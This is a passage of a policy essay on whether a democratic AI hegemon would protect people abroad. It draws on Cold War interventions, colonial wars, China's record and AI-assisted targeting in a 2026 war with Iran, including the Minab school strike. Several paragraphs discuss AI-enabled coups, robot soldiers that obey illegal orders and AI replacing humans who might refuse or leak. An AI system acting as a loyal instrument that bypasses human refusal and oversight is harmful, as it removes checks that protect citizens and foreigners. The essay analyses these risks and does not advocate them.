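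In Japan, American occupiers drafted a constitution that made the emperor a figurehead and guaranteed women equal rights, and Japanese voters have kept it unamended since. Okinawans fared worse, because American officers held final authority over their islands until 1972 and took a lot of farmland for bases.

In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten give the United States less credit for these successes. Japan and West Germany already had industrial economies and fairly homogeneous populations. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, the Allies restored democracies that Germany had interrupted. But these conditions helped only where the dominant power allowed democracy. Czechoslovakia had also been industrial and democratic before the war, and it still spent four decades under a Soviet-backed dictatorship.

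The contrast is much weaker in Latin America. In *The Cold War in Central America, 1975–1991* (2010), the historian John Coatsworth wrote that between 1960 and 1990 the region had far more political prisoners, torture victims and executions of peaceful dissenters than the Soviet Union and its European satellites. That period begins after Stalin's worst crimes, and Latin American governments committed many of these abuses for their own reasons. Even so, a peaceful dissenter in the 1970s was probably more likely to survive in Hungary than in Guatemala.

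The two superpowers also differed less in their wars in poorer countries. The Soviet war in Afghanistan, from 1979 to 1989, killed perhaps a million Afghans, and the American war in Vietnam killed at least as many Vietnamese. If people abroad fared much better under the democratic superpower during the Cold War, they were mainly people in rich countries whom the United States wanted as partners.

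### What happened to the countries they intervened in

Several studies have directly compared American and Soviet interventions. *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) found that democracy fell by about a third after interventions by either power. It covers 127 countries during the Cold War. The CIA helped to install leaders in 24 of them, and the Soviet secret services did so in 16. The study tests whether an intervention in one five-year period was followed by less democracy in the next, taking account of how democratic the country was to begin with. It also tries to allow for the possibility that the superpowers chose countries already heading for dictatorship.

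The proposed explanation is that both superpowers wanted their clients to repress local opponents, Communists in American client states and anti-Communists in Soviet ones. Parliaments and courts make repression harder, so neither superpower had a reason to protect them.

Berger, Corvalan and colleagues (2013) state the result more cautiously in *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* They found a robust decline in democracy where the United States propped up a leader. The Soviet effect was about the same size but not robustly significant, perhaps only because there were fewer Soviet cases to study. The damage faded once an intervention ended, but it was large when the intervention was long.

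These studies undermine the idea that a democratic intervener tends to leave a democracy in place, but they do not show that the two powers were equally bad for people abroad. A democracy score records elections and limits on rulers, so it misses much of the difference between a mild dictatorship and a murderous one. The score also could hardly fall further once the Soviet Union had reduced a country to one-party rule, however long Soviet control lasted.

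Downes and Monten support that conclusion in *Forced to Be Free?* with seventy cases from the twentieth century in which outsiders replaced a government. On average, the target countries became no more democratic than similar countries left alone. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Sponsoring elections helped only where the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous or had governed itself before. They point out that poor and weak countries are the easiest to invade and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

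They found the worst prospects where the intervener removed a leader but kept the regime, as the United States did in Venezuela in January 2026. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) extended the analysis to two centuries and found that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely.

These results and Boix's can both be true, because the two kinds of study cover different people. A democratic hegemon may damage most of the countries it attacks and still improve the prospects of those it leaves alone, where local democrats can count on its sympathy or at least need not fear a hostile army.

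### Who spares civilians in war?

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes's study of wars between states since 1816, found that democracies were at least as likely as other states to target enemy civilians deliberately, and perhaps more likely in long wars of attrition. This suggests that democratic values did little to restrain violence against foreigners in these wars. States targeted civilians mostly when they were desperate to win and to limit their own losses, or when they wanted to annex land and remove the people living on it. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, for example, contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths, while few Britons died enforcing it.

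The first of these motives could be stronger in a democracy. Elected leaders expect voters to punish them for dead soldiers, so they gain by shifting a war's deaths onto foreigners, who cannot vote. The American respondents who approved of a nuclear strike on Iran to save 20,000 soldiers were also willing to have foreigners die in the soldiers' place.

*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no sign that a state's form of government, or its signature on the Hague or Geneva Conventions, affected how many civilians it intentionally killed. Long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and ambitious war aims all led to more killing.

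Studies of averages can miss the worst cases, though, and these may matter most when the winner has unlimited power. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, most of them from countries it had invaded or dominated, and it expected its plans for Eastern Europe to kill or displace tens of millions of Slavs. No democracy did anything comparable to a foreign population in the twentieth century.

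An elected government may still exterminate people. Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), describes how the Native population of California fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Disease and hunger caused many of those deaths, but the elected state government also paid militias to hunt Native people down. Native Californians lived inside the country but had no more say over its government than foreigners did.

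### France in Algeria

The best argument that democratic publics protect foreigners comes from colonial wars. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argues that a strong state can usually defeat a guerrilla movement if it is brutal enough, but that modern democracies cannot keep up the brutality. They need the cooperation of educated citizens, some of whom object to the killing and some to their own army's casualties. If the government hides what it is doing, it loses the trust of still more people when the truth comes out.

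Algeria is his leading example. When the war of independence began in 1954, Algeria was legally part of France, with about a million European settlers and about nine million Muslims, whose votes counted for far less. In 1957 French paratroopers broke the rebel network in Algiers by arresting and torturing suspects on a large scale. In February 1958 Henri Alleg, a Communist newspaper editor, published *La Question*, an account of his torture. It sold about 60,000 copies before the government seized it. Intellectuals, priests and students protested, and in 1960, 121 writers and artists publicly defended young men who refused to serve.

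By then the army had largely defeated the guerrillas in the field. Yet in January 1961 three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum supported self-determination for Algeria. Four generals attempted a coup that April to keep the colony, but many of their conscripts would not follow them. Algeria became independent in July 1962. A dictatorship could have ignored most of this opposition, so French democracy deserves some of the credit for Algeria's independence.

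But the correction took nearly eight years. Several hundred thousand Algerians died (1.5 million according to the Algerian government), and the French army moved about two million people from their villages into camps. French amnesties then protected torturers from prosecution. Many French voters wanted the war to end because their sons were conscripted to fight it and their taxes funded it. De Gaulle had also concluded that the colony was holding France back.

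Merom's explanation may not apply much beyond his cases. In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Jason Lyall compared insurgencies since 1800 and found that democracies were no more likely to lose than similar autocracies, and did not give up sooner. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan after nine years, though its leaders faced no election over the war.

### China's conduct since 1979

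China is the authoritarian state most likely to lead in AI, and comparing it with the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany may be unfair. China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian regime that had killed well over a million people while China supported it. The invasion lasted about a month and killed tens of thousands on both sides. Since then Chinese forces have killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988 and 20 Indian soldiers in a border fight in 2020, but China has not invaded another country or overthrown a distant government.

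This record supports Robinson's point that a state can be repressive at home without being aggressive abroad. In his response to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky also calls China "a largely non-proselytizing rising power" that prefers business deals to exporting its system, though he adds that rising powers have rarely stayed so modest.

Repression at home may even have made China more accommodating towards its neighbours. M. Taylor Fravel found in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that China offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and was usually willing to accept less than half of the contested land. It was most willing to compromise when it faced unrest in places such as Tibet and Xinjiang and needed neighbouring states to stop helping the rebels.

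Tibet is also the first counterexample to this argument. Chinese troops entered it in 1950, after it had governed itself for almost forty years, and crushed an uprising there in 1959. China does not count this as aggression because it regards Tibet as Chinese territory. That is little comfort to people abroad, since a powerful state can make the same claim about any territory it wants to rule.

China makes the same claim about Taiwan, where 23 million people elect their own government, and refuses to rule out taking the island by force. American military power is one reason it has not tried. China also claims most of the South China Sea. An international tribunal found in 2016 that much of this claim had no legal basis, but China rejected the ruling, as the United States had rejected the judgment for Nicaragua thirty years earlier. Chinese coastguard ships have since rammed Philippine vessels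 and fired water cannon at them.

Some of China's critics are not safe in other countries either. In October 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who published gossipy books about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand. He reappeared in Chinese custody, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million each for eight activists living abroad. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, reported in 2021 that China ran the most extensive campaign of any government against its exiles.

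Most of these victims have some tie to China by birth, ancestry or a territorial claim. People in Peru or Nigeria with no such tie have had less to fear from the Chinese state than Vietnamese people, Tibetans or Uyghur exiles. But the United States has been stronger than China throughout the period since 1979, so nobody can tell how much of China's restraint was by choice. The evidence from places where China could act with little risk is mixed. It has aggressively confronted the Philippines at sea, but has not tried to conquer Mongolia or Laos.

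### A winner without rivals

No AI hegemon has ever existed, so applying any of this to one is extrapolation. Boix's theory implies that a democracy with no rival has the least reason to support dictators, which is encouraging. But Gunitsky observes that a hegemon's conduct also depends on how threatened it feels. In the 1990s the United States had few constraints and saw few threats. After September 2001 it felt endangered and, still with few constraints, began to replace foreign governments by force. A hegemon with unbeatable AI might feel completely secure, or it might equally come to see every foreign laboratory that could produce a pathogen or a competing AI system as a threat.

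Competition may also partly explain America's best behaviour. In April 1945 the American government ordered its commander in Germany not to rehabilitate the economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. It replaced that order in July 1947, after deciding that a prosperous West Germany would help to contain the Soviet Union. Without that rival, German recovery would have mattered less to the American government.

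The Philippines came closer to facing a democracy that they could not resist and nobody else would restrain. The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898, then defeated an independence movement in a war in which some 200,000 civilians died, mostly of hunger and disease. In 1934 Congress passed a law setting a timetable for independence, which the islands gained in 1946. Many Americans had opposed colonial rule on principle from the start. But votes for the law also came from farm states that wanted tariffs on Filipino sugar and coconut oil, and from supporters of labour unions that wanted to keep Filipino workers out. The law also cut immigration from the islands to 50 people a year.

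Filipinos had lobbied Washington for independence for decades but could not force it. They benefited from a government whose policy could change when different interests gained power, even if those interests cared little about them. People under an authoritarian hegemon can also benefit from a change of leader, as Eastern Europeans did when Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send in the army in 1989. But that change took more than forty years to come, and it depended on a reformer taking over a system that was already failing. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, such a reformer might never come to power. Since the damage from Cold War interventions faded only after the interventions ended, the chance that a democratic hegemon will eventually stop intervening could matter more to people abroad than how it behaves in any given year.

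## Would advanced AI weaken the checks that have protected people abroad?

Elections alone have seldom stopped a democracy from harming people abroad. France gave up Algeria partly because its conscripts were fighting there and its taxpayers were funding the war. Congress cut off aid to the Angolan factions because it feared another Vietnam, and the United States agreed to a ceasefire with Iran after petrol prices rose. Rival powers have deterred some interventions, and a few soldiers and officials have refused orders or made them public. A democratic AI hegemon would still hold elections, but advanced AI could weaken most of the other checks.

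### Who bears the cost of a war

*Democratic Militarism* (2014), by the political scientist Jonathan Caverley, explains how voters can come to want more wars than are good for their country. A voter in the middle of the income distribution earns less than the average, because a few very high earners pull the average up, so she pays a less than average share of the taxes that fund the military. If the military relies on aircraft and missiles instead of conscripts, her family is also unlikely to do the fighting. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses.

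Suppose, for example, that five people earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 350, and a war would cost each of them 10 per cent of their income, or 50 in total. Each expects a benefit worth 6, so the total benefit is only 30. But the three poorest would pay only 2, 3 and 4, so they would gain from the war, and they can outvote the other two. They have not been deceived, so a better-informed debate would not change their minds.

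Caverley's theory fits some of what voters told pollsters. In 2011, after a decade of war in Afghanistan and eight years in Iraq, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In a 1967 poll about Vietnam, 31 per cent named casualties or killing as what troubled them most about the war, and only 7 per cent named its rising cost. This suggests that deaths trouble voters most, and machines could prevent most of the deaths on the side that uses them. Caverley also thinks that low casualties help explain why such wars last so long. The wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan all lasted more than seven years, although George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff in the Second World War, had said that a democracy could not fight a Seven Years' War.

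In *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, Caverley reports that opinion data from several democracies support his account of how voters shift the costs. He told Holland (2014, *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*) that poorer and working-class people are now more likely to favour military action.

Other political scientists doubt the theory's starting point. In a roundtable on the book (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake notes that research on other kinds of spending has found little support for the same median-voter model. Payroll and sales taxes fall heavily on ordinary earners, and rich people influence policy in ways other than voting. Elizabeth Saunders adds that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy, which leaves leaders free to decide. Lake also expects autocracies to be even more aggressive, since their rulers can make the poor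 pay for a war and fight in it. His criticism weakens the claim that democracies are especially warlike, but he does not dispute that people support more wars when the wars burden them less.

American deaths were already low in the war with Iran. By November 2026 the Pentagon had acknowledged 23 military deaths and put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting in *The Atlantic*. More people died at the school in Minab on the first day than the United States lost in the whole war. AI would also make the financial cost matter less if the economy grew by tens of per cent a year, as *Situational Awareness* predicts. At 30 per cent a year, a war that cost 1 per cent of national income today would cost less than 0.1 per cent after ten years.

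### Do people support more force when machines do the fighting?

Drones provide a partial test, because their pilots can sit thousands of miles from the target. McDonald and Walsh (2020) note that earlier experiments found more public support for force when weapons such as drones removed the risk to soldiers, but think these experiments may overstate the effect. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts where ground troops would be in particular danger, so respondents who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from those who read about an infantry raid. Some of the difference in support could therefore come from assumptions about the conflict rather than from the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe the effects of drones as "important but nuanced".

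People do not approve of a strike merely because it is safe for their own side, and concern for civilians reduces their support. In The American Prospect, Walsh described an experiment in which 1,248 Americans recruited online read a hypothetical news story about planned strikes on terrorists. It tested whether American casualties, failure or civilian deaths mattered most to them. In his 2013 article on precision weapons, the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support the most. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) also found that people judge a strike partly by how the country uses its drones and what limits it accepts to protect civilians.

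Fewer experiments have examined weapons that choose their own targets. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a notice of a cross-national experiment, reports that surveys often find opposition to these weapons, but that in American experiments support depends on the circumstances. Most earlier experiments included only Americans, and the scenarios often involved terrorists, which may have made people more willing to approve. The evidence therefore gives some support to the expectation that people are more likely to support a war when it is safer. No country has fought a war entirely with machines, so the evidence does not show how people would react to one.

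### Resistance without an army

People abroad have often protected themselves by making an occupation too painful to continue. By Caverley's count, democracies won 62 per cent of their wars between states but only 47 per cent of their campaigns against insurgents abroad. He attributes much of the difference to their preference for machines over soldiers. An occupying army has to know who the insurgents are and protect the people who inform on them, and aircraft are bad at both.

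Advanced AI could translate every intercepted phone call, recognize faces at checkpoints and keep track of a suspect's relatives and friends, while robots patrolled streets too dangerous for soldiers. Guerrillas might then be unable to hide among the population. And with robots in place of soldiers, insurgents could no longer end an occupation by inflicting casualties that turned the occupier's public against it.

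Current systems are far from this. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). Cheap drones also help the weaker side. On 1 March 2026, despite the United States' large technological lead over Iran, an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

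### Rivals and nuclear weapons

In Monteiro's account, nuclear states have the most reliable protection against a dominant power, because they could destroy whole cities in retaliation for an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this protection too. He says it could find submarines and mobile launchers, and he expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of what he describes as 300 missiles.

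That attack is a weak precedent for nuclear war, because about half of the weapons were slow drones and the defenders had hours to prepare. Russia has roughly 1,700 long-range nuclear warheads deployed, so a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let 17 through. A leader could not test a disarming strike in advance, and would have to risk several cities on a system that had never faced a real attack. A rival that saw its deterrent weakening could also build more weapons, keep them ready to launch at the first warning, or strike while it still could. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

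Given these doubts, nuclear deterrence would probably survive a modest lead in AI, though perhaps not a large one. But most people abroad have no nuclear weapons to protect them. They depend on conventional forces, trade or a powerful ally, and an AI hegemon could overcome these protections long before it could safely attack Russia.

### Soldiers who refuse and officials who talk

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired, and had the villagers flown to safety. A year later Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon. Seymour Hersh published the story that November.

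Thompson could intervene because the army needed people to fly its helicopters, and Ridenhour could report the killings because the killers had talked. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organization Forethought examines what would happen without this dependence on people. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and civil servants. In one of its scenarios, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then obey some orders that turn out to be illegal. AI could also develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

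Amodei similarly worries that autonomous weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Forethought and Amodei are mainly concerned with attacks on a country's own political system. An operation abroad would require much less than a coup, because the leader would not have to defeat the courts, the legislature and a hostile public. The leader would only need enough people willing to plan the operation and carry it out, and AI could make that number very small. Forethought thinks that someone who staged a coup in the country leading in AI could end up controlling the rest of the world as well. People abroad would then lose even the limited protection they get from the hegemon's voters.

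The number of people involved also affects the chance of a leak. If n people know about an operation and each independently has a chance q of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is 50 per cent among 69 people and 25 per cent among 29. People do not decide independently, since one leak may encourage or frighten others, but a smaller group will usually keep a secret better.

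Human refusal has never been very reliable, though. Thompson was unusual, and most of the soldiers at My Lai joined in the massacre or did nothing to stop it. AI also gives some new people a chance to refuse. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone footage and other intelligence with AI, after its employees protested. The contractor Palantir took its place, so the work continued (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions from its contract might have a similar result if other suppliers accept the government's terms.

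### The leader's choice with AI

The earlier condition for harming people abroad, G − C − R > p × a × H, can show the combined effect of these changes. In the first example, the gain at home (G) was 10, the cost to citizens (C) was 3 and the cost that outsiders could impose (R) was 4. The harm abroad (H) was 200 and voters had a 50% chance (p) of learning about it, so they stopped the action if they gave that harm a weight (a) above 0.03.

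Suppose AI cuts C to 1 because no soldiers die, R to 1 because the target can hardly resist, and p to 0.25 because fewer people know. The leader's overall gain rises from 3 to 8, while the expected penalty falls from 100a to 50a. Voters now have to give foreign harm a weight above 0.16 to stop the same action, more than five times the earlier threshold. At a weight of 0.04, the rough estimate from the British experiment, voters would stop the leader in the first example but not in the second.

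All of these numbers are invented, so the table separates the assumptions to show how much each contributes.

| What changes | Leader's overall gain | Chance that voters learn | Weight needed to stop the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (first example) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Only the costs fall | 8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Only the chance of exposure falls | 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Both fall | 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
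| The costs fall but exposure becomes certain | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

Lowering the costs has such a large effect because they originally offset 7 of the leader's gain of 10. If the gain had been 100, the same cut would have raised the net gain only from 93 to 98, and the chance of exposure would have mattered far more. The example also assumes that AI does not change H or a. The result would be different if AI made voters care more about civilians or made weapons more accurate.

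### AI in American operations in 2026

AI already helps the American military choose targets. According to *Military Times*, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. The system uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. *The Washington Post* reported that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the war with Iran, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

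One of those targets was the school in Minab. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, which NDTV summarized in *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

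How far AI was to blame is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who said that people had compiled the target list and missed the changes, which AI might have caught by comparing old and new images. Bloomberg's sources agreed that the information was out of date, but said some military personnel had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag such problems. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The former officials and Bloomberg's sources can both be right, since people may check less carefully when they think a machine is checking for them.

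Hegseth's cuts had also left few people to prevent such mistakes. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff had shrunk by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike. Military rules did not require such a review, so it might not have happened even with a full staff.

Democrats in Congress asked repeatedly for an explanation. In March, 46 senators and more than 120 House members wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether Maven had helped to select the school. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie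 introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the strike. So harm to foreigners became a political issue, and not only for the opposition.

The Pentagon still kept its findings secret. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Voters therefore could not consider the report. Both the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill contained provisions to force its release. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reported that Democrats would control both houses from January 2027 and planned to investigate the war.

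In mid-November a general met at least three of the families of the six soldiers killed in Kuwait to explain the army's investigation, in one case for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Several relatives came away frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability, but they had been able to question someone. The parents in Minab had no such meeting. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, and reached the same conclusion about another American attack that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. But the mission's findings are not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

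### Could AI make force more precise?

Supporters of military AI expect it to save civilians by identifying targets more accurately. A system that compared every target with recent images and public records could have found the school's website. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Software could run these checks on thousands of targets when there are too few specialists to review each one.

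The early evidence is discouraging but inconclusive. Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven was deployed there in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the government has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so the increase could have had little to do with AI.

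Better detection does not necessarily spare civilians. During the 2019 raid that killed Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but this did not establish who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Shabibi, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), identifies the men inside as farm workers on their way home from an olive press, based on the survivor's account to NPR. Two died, and the survivor lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim.

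Greater precision could also lead the hegemon to use weapons more often. If AI cut the harm from an operation in the second example from 200 to 20, voters could not stop it even if they cared as much about foreigners as about themselves, because the expected penalty would be at most 5, against an overall gain of 8. Ten such operations would do as much harm as the original one, so people abroad would still be better off if the hegemon carried out fewer than ten. Walsh also found that people expect precise weapons to spare civilians, which gives some hope that voters would object to the mistakes.

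### Better evidence and machines that refuse

AI could also make harm abroad much harder to hide. In Iraq, Khan and Gopal had to visit the sites of air strikes to investigate them. A small newsroom with advanced AI could translate local reports from every town in a war zone, match them with satellite images and compare the results with official statements within hours. In the table, if exposure is certain, the weight that voters need falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which offsets most of the effect of cheaper wars. But governments could use the same technology to produce convincing false evidence, or dismiss real footage as fake. Journalists would still have to get people's attention, and the evening news would not have room for more stories.

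Machines can keep fuller records than people do. During the Iran-Contra affair, members of Reagan's staff deleted thousands of electronic messages, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes. An AI targeting system could preserve the data it used, the alternatives it considered and the name of whoever approved the strike, so investigators would not have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty. But such a record would help people abroad only if someone could force the government to release it. In July 2026 Trump said of the Minab strike, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." The military's own inquiry had apparently worked out most of it, so the main obstacle was the decision to withhold the findings.

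Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. A well-trained system might do this more reliably than soldiers, since it would not be afraid of its commander or angry about a dead friend, and every copy would refuse. At My Lai this could have saved hundreds of people. But the protection would depend on who trained the system, whether the government could replace it with a more obedient one, and whether its information was accurate. A system that refused to attack schools would still have approved the strike on Minab if the database had listed the school as a naval building. And even a perfectly law-abiding system would allow the many things that American law lets the government do to foreigners but not to citizens.

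AI could make generosity much cheaper. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years, it would be almost 14 times as large, and a programme like PEPFAR would take up a tiny share of it. A hegemon might also be able to give billions of people medicines, tutoring and scientific advice at very little cost. Even voters who gave foreigners a weight of 0.04 might support aid that did a great deal of good and cost them almost nothing. But while American income per person has more than tripled since the early 1960s, official aid has fallen from over 0.5 per cent of national income to about 0.2 per cent.

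## What hold would other countries have over a democratic AI hegemon?

American aid has not grown as fast as American wealth, so people abroad have reason to want more than a rich hegemon's goodwill. They cannot vote in its elections, but their governments can bargain with it, especially before its lead becomes decisive. Supporters of a democratic victory have described some of the terms those governments could expect.

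### The terms on offer

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a coalition in which each nation keeps "full authority over its own affairs". Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to adversaries, pool intelligence, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Meanwhile, members would try to make staying outside less and less attractive.

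The promise of full authority covers only members, who would have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. That condition could help people abroad, since a government that badly wanted chips might stop spying on its citizens to qualify for them. But Amodei doesn't explain who would judge whether a country met the standards, how members would vote, or how an excluded country could appeal. In principle the standards would bind the United States too, but if an American government broke them, the other members would have to expel the country that designs most of the chips.

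Autocracies would face harsher treatment. In his January essay, Amodei says he wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also says autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He calls this a stronger version of his position and does not propose to overthrow anyone. But a future president could use the argument to justify regime change, and during the Cold War officials in Washington decided which governments counted as democracies.

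Aschenbrenner's terms for autocracies are in one respect more generous. Situational Awareness proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win the AI race, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He models the deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Under its central treaty, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and the other members cannot make them disarm.

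A country that took Aschenbrenner's deal would have to trust the hegemon's promise after losing the means to punish a breach. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many of the renewed penalties fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. European companies left Iran even though their governments still supported the agreement. Supporters of a democratic hegemon say its main advantage is the ability to reverse course, but that ability also makes its promises less reliable, because voters may elect a president who wants to break them.

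### Who could refuse

The 2025 disputes over trade and technology suggest what different countries can refuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the European Union accepted high American tariffs in exchange for access to the American market, explaining that it depended on the United States for security. China rejected similar terms. It shut out American goods and counted on the farm states that sell to China to press for a settlement. It also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and missiles. The Trump administration eventually rolled back its tariffs and narrowed some of the export restrictions it had proposed, so an authoritarian rival got better terms than America's democratic allies.

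Few countries could copy China. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who writes about sanctions, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to have this kind of leverage. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. The American equivalents are the dollar, which features in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia's chips, which have more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market. A country that exports coffee or copper has competitors. It could refuse to join Amodei's coalition, but it would have to buy its chips from China, and if China had lost the contest, it might have no supplier outside the coalition.

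Small allies have already experienced this. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, objected that the rule would divide the EU's single market. Seven Republican senators and several American companies, including Nvidia and Oracle, also opposed it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of it took effect.

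Turkel argues that the American system's "ability to self-correct" distinguishes it from China's, and the quick withdrawal partly supports him. But the Baltic states wanted to buy chips that Nvidia wanted to sell, and they would have had much weaker allies in Washington if their interests had conflicted with Nvidia's.

Countries that rely on the hegemon for their defence are the least able to refuse it. In March 2025, days after President Zelensky quarrelled with Trump in the Oval Office, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and cut off its access to some commercial satellite images. It restored both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The coalition's pooled intelligence would protect its members better than most could protect themselves, but relying on it would expose them to the same pressure.

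### What a permanent victory would require

These terms matter less if no country can keep a decisive lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military competition in AI has no finish line, because rivals soon copy whatever the leader discovers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

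Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win in a lasting sense only by permanently disabling its rival. It would have to conquer its competitor, destroy its competitor's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it accepted subordination. They think politicians who want to "win" should tell voters if this is what they mean.

Their argument challenges anyone who expects a democratic winner to be benign. A winner that respected other countries' independence would soon have rivals again, while one that kept rivals from emerging would have to treat people abroad in ways that no theory of accountability could excuse. Aschenbrenner tries to avoid this choice by proposing a deal in which rivals agree to limits, but they would agree because they had already lost.

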